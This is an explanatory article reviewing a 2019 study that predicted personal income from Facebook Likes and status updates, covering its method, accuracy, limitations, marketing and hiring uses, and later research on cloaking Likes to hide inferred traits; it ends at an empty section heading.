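# Predicting personal income from Facebook profiles: the 2019 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues

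## What the study asked and how the model was built

Matz and colleagues (2019) tested whether a computer can estimate a person's income from what they have liked and written on Facebook. Sandra Matz (Columbia Business School), Jochen Menges (University of Zurich), David Stillwell (University of Cambridge) and H. Andrew Schwartz (Stony Brook University) published the study, *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, in PLOS ONE on 28 March 2019. For 2,623 US Facebook users, the estimates correlated with self-reported incomes at r = 0.43.

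A correlation, written r, runs from -1 to 1. At 1, predicted and reported incomes would lie exactly on a rising straight line. At 0, they would have no straight-line relation. At 0.43, people with higher predictions tend to earn more, with many exceptions. A constant error does not affect r, so a model whose predictions were all exactly $10,000 too high would still score 1.

Income is worth predicting mostly because other people can use the information. Matz and colleagues give the example of Hewlett-Packard, whose printers cost from $30 to $5,000. The company wastes an advert if it shows the expensive printer to somebody who cannot afford it, and perhaps also if it shows the cheap one to somebody used to better printers. An employer who knows that a candidate now earns about $70,000 can make a first offer that is ambitious but still plausible.

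People often prefer to keep their income private. Fewer than one in ten users of online dating sites state theirs, and although US employees have had a legal right to discuss their pay since 1935, social norms still discourage it. There are good reasons for this privacy. A payday lender could target its most expensive loans at the people least able to repay them, and employers who base a new salary on the previous one perpetuate any past underpayment of women. In late 2017, several large US cities barred hiring managers from asking about past pay. Matz and colleagues doubted that such bans would be enough, because employers could still estimate past pay without asking.

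### Where the method came from

The technique was several years old by then. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) had used Facebook Likes to predict traits that people usually consider private. They made a table with a row for each of 58,466 US volunteers and a column for each of 55,814 different Likes. They compressed the columns to 100 with singular value decomposition (SVD, explained below) and entered each person's 100 numbers into a regression, a formula that weights each number and adds up the results. For a few traits, such as sexual orientation and drug use, they had data on fewer people and kept only 30 columns.

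Their accuracy figures became famous. The model correctly distinguished African Americans from Caucasian Americans in 95% of cases, men from women in 93%, gay from heterosexual men in 88%, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. It was least accurate, at 60%, when predicting whether a user's parents had stayed together until the user was 21.

These percentages refer to pairs. If one gay man and one heterosexual man are chosen at random, the model gives the gay man the higher score 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Picking out the gay men from the whole sample is much harder, since only 4.3% of the men were labeled gay.

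For traits measured on a scale, Kosinski and colleagues reported correlations. The highest was for age (r = 0.75), compared with 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. The correlation for the personality trait of Openness was 0.43, close to the 0.50 correlation between people's scores when they took the same questionnaire twice.

The model also worked without obvious clues. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay Page, so the predictions relied on popular and only mildly informative Likes such as "Britney Spears". "Curly Fries" was one of the best predictors of high intelligence, though nobody had a good explanation for this.

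Kosinski and colleagues' list of attributes did not include income, but they expected other attributes to be predictable given suitable training data. Preoţiuc-Pietro, Volkova and colleagues (2015) had tried to predict the income of Twitter users in *Studying User Income through Language, Behaviour and Affect in Social Media*. They assigned each user the mean UK pay for their occupational group. This method gives two accountants the same income even if one works for a major strategy consultancy and the other advises small firms from home, so a model trained on these figures cannot learn about income differences within an occupation. Matz and colleagues wanted figures for individuals, so they asked people to report their own income.

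### The participants and their data

Matz and colleagues recruited participants in early 2015 through a paid panel run by the survey company Qualtrics, aiming for a sample of US Facebook users that was representative in gender and income. Of the 7,180 people who responded, they kept 2,623. They excluded 2,461 people who failed a question testing whether they were paying attention, 516 whose Facebook ID appeared in the data more than once, and 1,580 who had fewer than 10 Likes or fewer than 500 words in their status updates.

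These exclusions removed nearly two thirds of the sample. The remaining participants were on average 35.9 years old and 60% were women, which Matz and colleagues found similar to US Facebook users in general. Their incomes followed the same pattern as the 2014 Census figures but leaned towards the low end, so the abstract's description of the sample as "income-representative" is a little generous. Because of the last exclusion, the result applies only to people who use Facebook a fair amount.

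The income question was broad. It asked for total income in US dollars, before tax and other deductions, for the calendar year 2014, and told people to include:

- pay from jobs or self-employment
- net income from a business, farm or rent
- pensions and dividends
- welfare and social security payments, and any other money received

So the model's target includes income other than salary, such as a pensioner's dividends. Participants reported their own income, and nobody checked it against a payslip or a tax return. The questionnaire took about five minutes and also covered zip code, age, gender, ethnicity, education, industry and a ten-item personality test. Matz and colleagues used these answers to build baseline models to compare with the Facebook data.

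The researchers first told participants in full what they would be sharing. Participants then gave informed consent and granted access to their status updates and their Likes of official Facebook Pages, but not their Likes of friends' photos and posts. An ethics committee at Cambridge's psychology department approved the study.

The average participant had 822 Likes and 18,377 words of status updates. The standard deviations were 1,470 Likes and 30,132 words, so a minority of very heavy users must have raised the averages, and most people probably had much less. The profiles were still rich compared with those used by Kosinski and colleagues, who had an average of 170 Likes per person. Because Likes accumulate and people seldom delete them, a profile may cover many years of somebody's life, while the income figure covers only 2014.

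### From a profile to a prediction

A regression needs numbers, so Matz and colleagues began by making two large tables with one row per user. In the first, each column is a Page, and the cell is 1 if the user liked that Page and 0 if not.

In the second table, the columns stand for words and for phrases of up to three words, such as "hit me up". Matz and colleagues followed *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language* (Park, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014), which had predicted personality from status updates with a model trained on 66,732 Facebook users. (Schwartz and Stillwell worked on both papers.) A program splits up whatever people have written, including emoticons, hashtags and slang such as "smh" ("shaking my head"), rather than searching for words from a fixed list. For each word or phrase, the table records what share of the user's writing it makes up and, as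 a 1 or 0, whether the user ever wrote it. Park and colleagues had found that for some words the 1 or 0 adds information and improves the predictions.

Matz and colleagues deliberately kept small words such as "the" and "me", which many text programs remove. Earlier research had found that more educated people use articles more often, and that depressed or anxious people write "me" more often.

The participants had more than 855,000 different Likes and more than 32.8 million different words and phrases, many of which belonged to only a handful of people. Matz and colleagues report that the input to the next step had nearly 100,000 columns, so they presumably dropped the rarest first, much as Park and colleagues had kept only words and phrases that at least 1% of their users wrote. That is still far too many columns for ordinary regression on 2,623 people. Some combination of weights will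 reproduce every income in the sample almost perfectly by fitting chance patterns, and then fail on anyone new. Statisticians call this overfitting, and the rest of the procedure is largely meant to prevent it.

The first defence is SVD. It rewrites a table M as a product of three others, M = UΣVᵀ. U has a row for each user, V has a row for each Page (or phrase), and Σ holds the strength of each pattern in the table, in descending order. A pattern is a set of Pages that the same people tend to like. Keeping only the strongest patterns reduces each user's row from thousands of zeros and ones to a short list of scores that measure how well the user fits each pattern. In their Stanford course on data mining, Leskovec and Ghashami (2022) illustrate this with a table of film ratings, from which SVD extracts one column for science fiction and another for romance without being given the genres.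 Matz and colleagues kept 300 columns for Likes and 700 for status updates.

They looked for these patterns in a much larger set of profiles, because most Pages were liked by only a few of their own 2,623 participants and the patterns would have been unreliable. The profiles came from myPersonality, a Facebook app Stillwell started in 2007 that offered personality tests with instant feedback. Stillwell and Kosinski (2015), in *myPersonality Project website*, report that six million people took one of its questionnaires before the app closed in 2012, and that about 40% of them agreed to donate their Facebook data. Kosinski, Matz and colleagues (2015), in *Facebook as a Research Tool for the Social Sciences*, put the share nearer 30%, with over two million donated profiles.

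The myPersonality users joined through friends' invitations, so they are not a random sample. That matters less here because the patterns show only which Likes and which phrases go together, not anyone's income. The age of the data is a greater limitation. myPersonality stopped in 2012 and the study's participants shared their profiles in 2015, so a Page or slang term that first appeared in between has no weight in any of the columns.

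Next comes the regression. Matz and colleagues predicted the logarithm of income, which makes the step from $20,000 to $40,000 count the same as the step from $50,000 to $100,000 and keeps a few very high earners from dominating the fit. They had up to 1,000 columns to weight, still a lot for this number of people, and here the second defence comes in. Ordinary regression picks the weights that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. Ridge regression minimises

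(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared weights),

where λ is a number that sets how heavily large weights count against the solution. A column gets a large weight only if it reduces the errors by enough to pay for it. The predictions come out more cautious, and usually better for people whom the model has not seen.

To test whether they really are better, Matz and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the participants at random into ten equal groups of about 262, fitted the model on nine groups, and used it to predict the incomes in the tenth. They did this ten times, leaving out a different group each time. Every participant's prediction therefore came from a model fitted without that participant's income, and the r of 0.43 is the correlation between these predictions and the reported incomes. This is a fair check against memorising, but it cannot show how well the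 model would predict income for people unlike the Qualtrics panel, because all ten groups came from that panel.

### A small invented example

This example uses four made-up users and five made-up Pages. It assumes that SVD on a larger set of users has already produced two columns. Column 1 gives a weight of 0.5 to each of the first four Pages, so it roughly counts how many popular Pages a person likes. Column 2 gives 0.5 to each of the two travel Pages and -0.5 to each of the two joke Pages. The fifth Page, a chess club, is so obscure that it has a weight of zero in both columns.

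| User | Beach Resort | Airport Lounge | Funny Pictures | Text Jokes | Chess Club | Column 1 | Column 2 | Reported income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | $100,000 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | $40,000 |
| Cara | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | -1.0 | $16,000 |
| Dev | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | left out |

Dev's score in column 2 is 0.5 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.5. Compression loses some detail, in this case Ben's membership of the chess club.

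The regression is then fitted to Ana, Ben and Cara, whose incomes in base-10 logarithms are about 5.0, 4.6 and 4.2, with an average of 4.6. All three have the same score in column 1, so that column can't account for the differences in their incomes and gets a weight of zero. In column 2, log income rises by 0.4 for each 1-point rise in score, so ordinary regression would give that column a weight of 0.4. Dev scores 0.5 in column 2, so his predicted log income would be 4.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 4.8, or about $63,000.

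Ridge regression gives a pattern based on only three people less weight than ordinary regression would. With λ set at 2, the weight falls from 0.8 / 2 = 0.4 to 0.8 / (2 + 2) = 0.2. (The 0.8 is the sum of each person's column 2 score times that person's distance from the average log income, and the first 2 in the denominator is the sum of their squared scores.) Dev's prediction becomes 4.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 4.7, or about $50,000.

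If Dev earns $32,000, the model's prediction is far off, and that error counts toward its measured accuracy. Cross-validation would then leave out Cara, Ben and Ana in turn, and calculate r from the four pairs of predicted and reported incomes. The real study did the same with ten groups of people and up to 1,000 columns.

### Ridge or LASSO

Matz and colleagues call their regression "ridge" in some places and "LASSO" in others, and once use both names in the same phrase, but the two are different methods. Ridge penalises the sum of the squared weights (the "L2" penalty), which makes all the weights smaller but hardly ever removes one. The lasso penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many of them to exactly zero and so drops those columns from the model. In the invented example, a lasso with the same λ of 2 would have given column 2 a weight of zero and predicted $40,000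 for Dev, the same as for everybody else.

Matz and colleagues very probably used ridge regression and called it "LASSO" by mistake. The paper describes an L2 penalty, which is the ridge penalty, and its language analysis follows the procedure of Park and colleagues, who used ridge. Anyone repeating the study should still try both.

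## How accurately Facebook data predicted income

Predictions from Likes alone correlated with reported income at r = 0.27, those from status updates alone at 0.41, and those from both together at 0.43. For comparison, Matz and colleagues also predicted the same people's incomes with the baseline models built from the questionnaire. "Demographics" here means gender, age and ethnicity, and "zip code income" means the income level of the person's zip code.

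The table gives the correlation for each set of facts, first alone and then with Facebook data added. The last column shows how many percentage points of explained variance Likes and status updates together added. These figures come from the rounded correlations, so each may be off by about a point.

| Facts in the model | Facts alone | With Likes | With status updates | With both | Variance added by both |
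|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 18 |
| Personality | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 16 |
| Demographics | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 16 |
| Zip code income | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 14 |
| Industry | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 12 |
| Education | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 10 |
| All socio-demographics | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 5 |
| All socio-demographics and personality | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 6 |

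### What the Facebook data added

According to the abstract, Facebook data explained an additional 6–16% of the variance in income, and both ends of that range follow from squaring the correlations. Personality alone explains 0.14², or about 2% of the variance. Adding the Facebook data raises this to 0.42², or about 18%, a gain of 16 points. The fullest set of facts explains 0.43², or about 18%, without the Facebook data and 0.49², or about 24%, with it, a gain of about 6 points.

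The 16 points mostly reflect how little the personality test predicted, but character may still affect pay. Osborne Groves, Gintis and Bowles (2001) suggested in *The Determinants of Earnings*, a survey of the economics literature, that attitudes to risk, hard work and patience all affect earnings. The test's ten questions about five broad traits will capture only some of that.

Predictions from Facebook data correlated with actual income at 0.43, and predictions from age, gender, ethnicity, education, industry and zip code combined correlated at 0.42. This difference is too small to be meaningful, because with 2,623 people each figure has a margin of error of about 0.03 either way. The two sources also overlap heavily. Each explains about 18% of the variance in income, and together they explain 23%, whereas they would explain about 36% if they carried unrelated information. The socio-demographic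 facts therefore account for roughly 13 of the 18 percentage points that the Facebook data explains.

Likes contributed very little. Adding them to the status updates raised r from 0.41 to 0.43, and adding them to the full socio-demographic facts did not raise it. One possible reason is that the SVD columns came from profiles no newer than 2012. Pages go out of date faster than ordinary words, so this would have weakened Likes more than status updates.

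Adding demographics to the Facebook data also left r at 0.43. This is less surprising, because Kosinski and colleagues had already shown that Likes predict age, gender and ethnicity quite well. More surprisingly, zip code, industry and education each added at most 0.01, but all the socio-demographic facts together raised r from 0.43 to 0.48. Some facts may be useful only in combination. For example, a low level of education may mean something different for a 19-year-old than for a 50-year-old. Matz and colleagues do not discuss this pattern.

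### What a correlation of 0.43 means

An r of 0.43 means that the predictions explain about 18% of the variance. The typical error is √(1 - 0.43²), or about 0.90, times the error from guessing the average for everybody, so the Facebook data reduce it by only about 10%. This percentage is smaller because variance is in squared units. The error calculation uses the logarithm of income and assumes that the predictions have no constant error.

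Another way to understand the figure is to pick two participants at random and let the model guess which of them earns more. If the predictions and the log incomes both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and do so jointly, the share of correct guesses is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. For r = 0.43 this is 64%, and for Likes alone it is 59%. A coin would get 50%.

Putting this in dollars requires an assumption about how widely incomes vary. If the average on the log scale corresponds to $40,000 and one standard deviation is a factor of 2.5 (round numbers for illustration, not results from the study), about two thirds of all people earn between $16,000 and $100,000. Among people for whom the model predicts $40,000, two thirds earn between about $17,500 and $91,500, which is not a much narrower range.

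The model is better at ranking two people when their incomes are far apart. On the same assumptions, it would correctly rank a person who earns $10,000 below one who earns $100,000 about 80% of the time. For people who earn $70,000 and $75,000, it would be right 51% of the time.

Matz and colleagues call the correlation of 0.43 a strong effect by the standards of psychology, and note that it is higher than similar methods had achieved for personality. The meta-analysis *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits* found an average correlation of 0.34 for predicting personality from Facebook data. But this comparison makes the income model look somewhat better than it is, because people's answers to a personality questionnaire vary from one occasion to the next, which limits how well any model can predict them. A year's income is a much more definite quantity, so the highest correlation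 a model could achieve is higher for income than for personality.

### Comparison with economists' models

Economists have long predicted earnings from other facts, and their results are a better benchmark. The classic formula, named after Jacob Mincer, uses years of schooling, years of potential work experience (age minus years of schooling minus six) and the square of that experience. Fulton, Fulton and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Orthogonal Design*, applied it to 2018 survey data on 21,226 white married American men with wage or salary income. It explained 16% of the variance in log earnings among men left out of the fitting. Adding schooling squared and the interaction between schooling and experience raised this to 18%.

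The Facebook model predicted income about as accurately as a formula that uses only a man's age and schooling. But unlike the Facebook sample, everyone in the survey sample had the same gender, ethnicity and marital status, so differences in these could not improve the formula's predictions.

Richer economic models predict income much more accurately. Vafa, Athey and Blei (2024), in *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models*, predicted log wages in a long-running survey of American families, using people aged 25 to 64 who had worked for at least 26 weeks. A standard regression explained 43% of the variance in data not used to fit it. Its predictors included education, years of full-time and part-time experience, industry, union coverage and 21 broad occupational groups. A lasso model that added 330 detailed occupations explained 46%. A neural network first trained on about 24 million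 résumés to predict a person's next job did best, explaining 52%. These results correspond to correlations (r) of about 0.65 to 0.72.

Part of the gap arises because Vafa and colleagues predicted the wages of people with fairly steady work, whereas the Facebook study's income figure also covers pensioners, students and people who worked for only part of the year. The rest probably comes from the predictors. The socio-demographic profile that Matz and colleagues describe as comprehensive omits occupation, work experience and hours worked, which are among the most obvious things to ask about when estimating income. It is unknown whether status updates would still add 5 or 6 points to a baseline that included these three variables.

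### Doubts about the sample and the income figure

The exclusions removed 63% of the respondents, and some of them are easy to defend. People who failed the attention check may also have answered carelessly about their income, and careless answers are of little use for training a model.

The exclusion of light users is a bigger problem for anybody who wants to use the result. If Matz and colleagues applied their criteria in the order listed, they had 4,203 people left after the first two checks and then excluded 38% of them for having too few Likes or too little text. A model would have less data on such people and would presumably predict their incomes less accurately.

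The sample's lean towards low incomes matters because, on a log scale, the step from $2,000 to $20,000 is as large as the step from $20,000 to $200,000. A model could therefore get a good part of its correlation by distinguishing students and occasional workers from full-time workers, even if it predicted differences in pay among full-time workers poorly. Matz and colleagues do not report accuracy for full-time workers separately, so we cannot know how much of the 0.43 comes from this. Zero has no logarithm, and they also do not explain how they treated anyone who reported no income.

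Errors in the reported incomes could have raised or lowered r. Random mistakes, such as misremembering last year's total, lower it. Matz and colleagues mention only this possibility, and expect that actual salary data would make the predictions more accurate. But some people like to appear richer than they are. If they exaggerate both on Facebook and in a survey, the model will learn to predict the exaggeration, and r will be higher than it would be with tax returns. The question also asked about total income, so the study doesn't show how accurately Facebook data predicts salary, which is what an employer would want to know.

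The cross-validation seems sound. Matz and colleagues took the numbers of SVD columns from earlier work rather than choosing those that gave the best result on their own data. But they did not test the finished model on a separate sample or at a later date. Slang and popular Pages change quickly, so a model that worked on profiles from 2015 may do worse on those from even a few years later.

Matz and colleagues write that they tested whether the Facebook data significantly improved on each baseline, but the p-values they report, all below 0.001, are for the correlations themselves. They show only that each correlation differs from zero, not that 0.49 differs from 0.43. With a sample this large, a gain of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference of 0.01 between two cells of the table is too small to be meaningful.

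### Replication and access to the data

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, formal critique or correction of the study. The closest supporting evidence is *Latent human traits in the language of social media* (2018), published a few months earlier. Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues derived a new set of personality traits from the language people used on social media, and these traits often predicted outcomes such as income better than questionnaire traits did. This agrees with the later study, in which status updates predicted income much better (0.41) than the personality test did (0.14). Matz and Stillwell co-wrote both papers, so the earlier one is not independent confirmation.

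Matz and colleagues did not make the data public because of their sensitivity, which is reasonable given that they contain people's incomes alongside years of their posts. Researchers who want to check the results can request the data from Matz or the Cambridge ethics committee if they meet the criteria for access to confidential data.

Collecting a new sample in the same way would now be difficult. In April 2018, Facebook (2018) announced that it would have to approve every app that asked for access to information such as Likes and posts, tightening a review process it had begun in 2014. A year later, four weeks after the income study appeared, O'Neil (2019) announced further restrictions for Facebook in *API Updates and Important Changes*. Apps "with minimal utility, such as personality quizzes" might no longer be allowed, and apps could not ask for data that did not improve the user's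 experience within the app. These restrictions would clearly affect a quiz like myPersonality, which had supplied the profiles for the SVD step.

Apps can still apply for permission to read a user's Likes and posts, but the uses allowed by Meta, Facebook's parent company, don't include academic research or income prediction. Apps may use Likes to personalise content, as in dating and music apps, or to let parents monitor their children. They may use posts for albums, sharing memories and parental monitoring. Researchers who wanted to repeat the study would probably need Meta's cooperation or another way for volunteers to share their data.

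These rules apply to outside developers. Meta still holds the Likes and posts and would need only the incomes of a few thousand users to train a similar model.

### Marketing and hiring

Matz and colleagues consider this level of accuracy good enough for targeted marketing but not for negotiating a salary. They reason that a marketer judges a campaign by its results over a group, so individual mistakes matter little as long as the group as a whole is better than a random one. The meta-analysis of personality predictions similarly concluded that the predictions, with an average r of 0.34, were unsuitable for assessing individuals but could be useful for groups.

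Suppose a company wants to advertise an expensive printer to the fifth of users with the highest incomes, and selects the fifth with the highest predicted incomes. If predicted and actual incomes are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.43, about 40% of the people it selects will be in the top fifth by actual income, compared with 20% of a random audience. Most of the adverts will still go to people outside the top fifth, but the company will reach about twice as many high earners for the same money.

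Matz and colleagues did not run an advertising experiment, so their study does not show whether using these predictions in advertising would be profitable. A company that already knows its customers' age, education, industry and zip code could expect nearly the same improvement without any Facebook data. Matz and colleagues thought larger retailers were the most likely to build such models. A retailer would need digital footprints and reported incomes for the same customers, and reasonably skilled data scientists. The researchers also thought specialist firms might sell ready-made income predictions to everyone else.

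Matz and colleagues describe marketing as a "low stakes" application, which is true of selling printers but less true of the payday loans mentioned in their introduction. A lender looking for poor people can also tolerate many individual mistakes, and the 40% figure applies equally to the bottom fifth, but the people who take the loans are harmed.

Hiring is different because an employer negotiates with one person at a time. Matz and colleagues write that their model can separate a very low income from a very high one, but not $70,000 from $75,000. Its errors are much larger than that example suggests. Under the assumptions used above, two thirds of the people for whom the model predicts $70,000 would earn between about $31,000 and $160,000, which is too wide a range for a hiring manager to base a first offer on. An employer can also just ask candidates what salary they expect. So the study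 gives little support to the worry in its introduction that employers could use profiles to get around bans on asking about past pay, at least with this model. Matz and colleagues do expect that combining several sources, such as LinkedIn and Twitter profiles and a candidate's CV, would improve accuracy.

One sentence near the end of the paper contradicts this by describing the predictions as "high enough for applications such as recruiting and salary negotiations". The word "not" is almost certainly missing, because the earlier discussion is unambiguous and the sentence begins with the garbled "However, but they are". The sentence also mentions that recruiters have a simple alternative to making a prediction, which is a reason against using the model.

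Matz and colleagues suggest one use in hiring that they think could help candidates. Companies increasingly screen applicants with software that learns from past decisions and can pick up old biases against people from poorer backgrounds. To check for such a bias, a company needs to know which applicants are poor. It could estimate this from their digital footprints and keep the estimates from the hiring manager. Because the check compares groups, individual errors matter less than they would in a negotiation, but systematic errors would still distort the result. For instance, if well-paid applicants who write in slang were counted as poor, the company could mistake a bias against slang for a bias against poorer applicants.

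## Which words and Likes went with income, and whether users can hide them

Matz and colleagues also looked for the individual Pages, words and phrases that correlated most strongly with income. They controlled for age and gender, in effect comparing people of the same age and gender. Without this step, the low-income list would largely have shown what young people like, because young people tend to earn less.

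### The twenty Likes

For each direction they published the ten Likes with the strongest correlations, though not the size of the correlations or the number of people who liked each Page. Grouped by type, with the longest names cut short, the Likes are:

| Type of Page | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes and remarks | "Don't EVER break a pinky promise…"; "Dentist Stop Talking to Me…"; "if i text a person in the same room…"; "We act like its a secret drug deal…"; "Having a 'sweatpants, hair tied…' day" | – |
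| Pictures and general entertainment | Funniest Pics; Amazing Things; All Things Tumblr | – |
| Musicians | Bullet for my Valentine; Eminem | Frankie J |
| Places to visit | – | Pier 39; The Cosmopolitan of Las Vegas; The Smith Center |
| Things to buy | – | Paula's Choice; Janie and Jack; X Out; It Works Skinny Wrap Team |
| Other | – | Beauty4Moms; Sheets |

Matz and colleagues describe the high-income Likes as concrete, expensive travel and retail brands. This description fits the Cosmopolitan, a casino hotel, and Janie and Jack, which sells smart children's clothes. It fits Pier 39 less well, since anyone can visit this San Francisco waterfront attraction for free. It also doesn't clearly fit Frankie J, who is a singer, or It Works, which sells its body wraps through self-employed distributors who are not obviously wealthy.

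Matz and colleagues are less convincing when they write that the low-income Likes refer to luxury "in a highly abstract and generalized way", giving "Amazing Things" as an example. That Page may have shown yachts and mansions, but we can't tell from its name, and none of the other nine has any visible connection with luxury. They are right that many of the names are entire phrases (five of the ten). It would be plainer to say that the high-income Pages are mostly for things people spend money on, while the low-income Pages are mostly free entertainment.

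Even that may read too much into the twenty Pages, because some of them are probably there by luck. If the researchers had tested 10,000 Pages with no real relation to income in a sample of 2,623 people, about ten would still show a correlation above 0.06. A real relation may not produce a much higher one. If 2% of the participants like a Page and typically earn about 60% more than everyone else, the correlation is only about 0.07 (assuming, as before, that one standard deviation of income is a factor of 2.5). So a list of the ten highest correlations will tend to mix real relations with flukes, and Frankie J could easily be a fluke. Cross-validation protects the accuracy figures from this problem.

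Some of the real signals may have little to do with money. Two of the ten high-income Pages are in Las Vegas, and one of them, the Smith Center, is a performing arts centre that presumably appeals mostly to locals. A few well-paid Las Vegas residents in the sample might have put it on the list.

The joke Pages sound like what teenagers liked around 2010, so they may still indicate youth even after adjusting for age. Earnings rise steeply in people's twenties and then level off, so a linear adjustment would leave part of the income difference between a 20-year-old and a 28-year-old. The paper does not specify whether the adjustment was linear.

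### The words

The words show a clearer pattern than the Likes. People with high incomes wrote more about travel ("vacation", "flight", "beach", "airport") and about pleasant things that cost money, such as shopping and celebrating. They also used more positive phrases, such as "excited to", and more phrases about the future, such as "looking forward to".

People with low incomes wrote more about themselves ("I need", "I got", "me") and used more slang, such as "idk" ("I don't know") and "cuz". They also used more negative words ("hurt", "hate", "bored"), swear words and emoticons.

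Matz and colleagues report that every word they show has a statistically significant relation to income, but they don't mention correcting for the large number of words they could have tested. Still, "vacation", "flight" and "airport" are unlikely to have all appeared by chance. The finding on negative emotion may be specific to Facebook, because the earlier Twitter study found more fear and anger at high incomes, although it also found more swearing at low ones, according to Penn Almanac's *Twitter Behavior Can Predict Users Income Level New Penn Research Shows*.

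In *What Your Online Self Reveals About You*, a December 2024 episode of the podcast Hidden Brain, Matz said that people with lower incomes talk more about themselves and about the present. She thought this was because it is very hard to think about anything else when you are struggling to afford food.

This is plausible, but the 2019 study can't test it. The study has only one income figure per person, so it can't show whether people start writing "I need" more often after losing a job, or stop after a pay rise. The published word list also supports the claim about the present only indirectly, by showing that high earners used more future-oriented words.

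Other explanations fit the same words. Education may teach people to write "because" instead of "cuz" and also raise their pay. Earlier research had found that depressed people write "me" more often, and depression can either cause low income or result from it. People may write "airport" because they fly for work.

Income itself must explain some of the vocabulary, since people who cannot afford a flight have less reason to write about one. But the lists are adjusted only for age and gender, so education, ethnicity, region or occupation could explain any word's link with income.

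### Many weak signals

These lists show which single items correlated most strongly with income. The model uses SVD columns, each of which combines a large number of Pages or phrases, so unliking the Cosmopolitan and posting less about the beach would not necessarily hide a user's high income.

An invented example shows how weak signals add up. Suppose 100 signals are unrelated to each other and each has a correlation of 0.04 with income. Each explains only 0.16% of the variance in income, but together they explain 16%, which is a correlation of 0.40, close to the 0.43 in the study. If every user hid ten of the signals, the correlation would fall only to 0.38.

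People also give many of these signals without knowing it. Matz distinguishes "identity claims", which people make on purpose, such as a post about a luxury holiday, from "behavioral residue", the traces they leave without thinking. She told Hidden Brain that talking about oneself and the present is behavioral residue. A user can decide not to mention a holiday, but using "me" less often for years would take unusual discipline.

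### Hiding Likes

Hiding one user's income is easier than hiding everyone's, because a few deletions may be enough to change one person's score. In *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016) proposed software that shows users which Likes led a model to its conclusion and lets them "cloak" those Likes. The platform keeps the cloaked Likes, but its model ignores them. On real Facebook data, a user had to cloak only a small portion of their Likes to stop an inference. Chen and colleagues also showed that a company could change its model to make cloaking harder.

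But people keep liking Pages after they hide earlier Likes. In *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (2023; published in *Big Data* in 2025), Goethals, Matz and colleagues tested how long the protection lasts. They used the Likes of 220,489 US volunteers from myPersonality, the app that also supplied the profiles for the income study's SVD step. They tried to hide gender, sexual orientation and political orientation, but did not test income.

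For each trait, they trained a logistic regression, a formula that turns a person's Likes into a score for how likely the person is to have the trait. They assumed an advertiser would target the people with the top 5% of scores. A search program then looked for the smallest set of Likes whose removal would bring a targeted user below that cutoff. The table shows the average number of Likes that had to be removed. The middle column shows how accurately the model picks out which of two random people has the trait, when only one of them does.

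| Inference | Pairs ranked correctly | Likes to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 95.2% | 8 |
| Woman | 95.2% | 6 |
| Gay man | 89.4% | 4 |
| Lesbian | 77.8% | 2 |
| Democrat | 77.3% | 3 |
| Republican | 82.1% | 6 |

These numbers are small compared with the average profile, which had about 90 to 130 Likes, depending on the group. But "hidden" here only means scoring below the cutoff for the advert, and somebody just below it still scores higher than almost 95% of users. Anyone who could see the scores would learn nearly as much as before.

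To simulate the passing of time, Goethals and colleagues removed a random half of each user's Likes, did the cloaking, and then gradually put the missing half back as if the user had just liked those Pages. They measured protection only among people whom the model would have targeted without cloaking at both the start and the end.

The effect of hiding Likes wore off quickly as users added new ones. Of the users who had hidden the Likes that marked them as men, 57.6% were still below the cutoff after adding 10% more Likes, and 21.5% were still below it after doubling their number of Likes. More than 80% of the people whom the model had targeted as Republicans became targets again.

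One user, whom Goethals and colleagues call John, starts with 88 Likes and a score of 0.161 for being a Republican, just above the cutoff of 0.148. Hiding "Conservative" and the fast-food chain "Chick-fil-A" lowers his score to 0.140. Later he has 175 Likes, including "Sarah Palin" and "Pro-Life Rocks". The cutoff has risen to 0.194 because everyone else has added Likes, but John's score is now 0.225, even with "Conservative" and "Chick-fil-A" still hidden.

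Goethals and colleagues therefore tried hiding whole groups of related Pages. They used a method similar to SVD to sort the Pages into 50 groups according to who liked them. If a user needs to hide one Page, the software hides every Page in the same group, including any that the user likes later. For John, it hides one group about right-wing politics and another about Christianity, and his later score stays at 0.126. Among the users hiding that they were men, 86.6% were still below the cutoff after their Likes had doubled.

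Two simpler methods worked less well. Hiding Likes by Facebook's own categories, such as "Public Figure", gave less protection than using the 50 groups and hid more Pages. Hiding enough individual Likes to bring a user below the top 10% instead of the top 5% helped at first, but the benefit faded quickly because future Likes were not hidden.

When people hid single Likes, those who really had the trait lost their protection sooner than those the model had targeted by mistake. A real Republican, for example, will probably go on liking Republican Pages, so this method works worst for people who actually have the trait they want to hide. Group cloaking almost removed this difference.

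The data have no dates, so Goethals and colleagues used a random sample of each person's Likes to simulate "future" ones. They acknowledge that this method does not account for changes in taste. In practice, protection might last longer for somebody whose interests are shifting.

Cloaking also has a drawback for users who like personalised services, because the hidden Likes are no longer available for other predictions. John keeps 173 of his 175 Likes if he hides single Pages and 149 if he hides groups of them. Goethals and colleagues checked how well the remaining Likes predicted the five broad personality traits. Accuracy fell more when users hid groups than when they hid single Likes, and it fell most when they hid their gender, but the losses were fairly small in most cases. The study does not show how much worse a playlist or a news feed would become.

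### Would this work for income?

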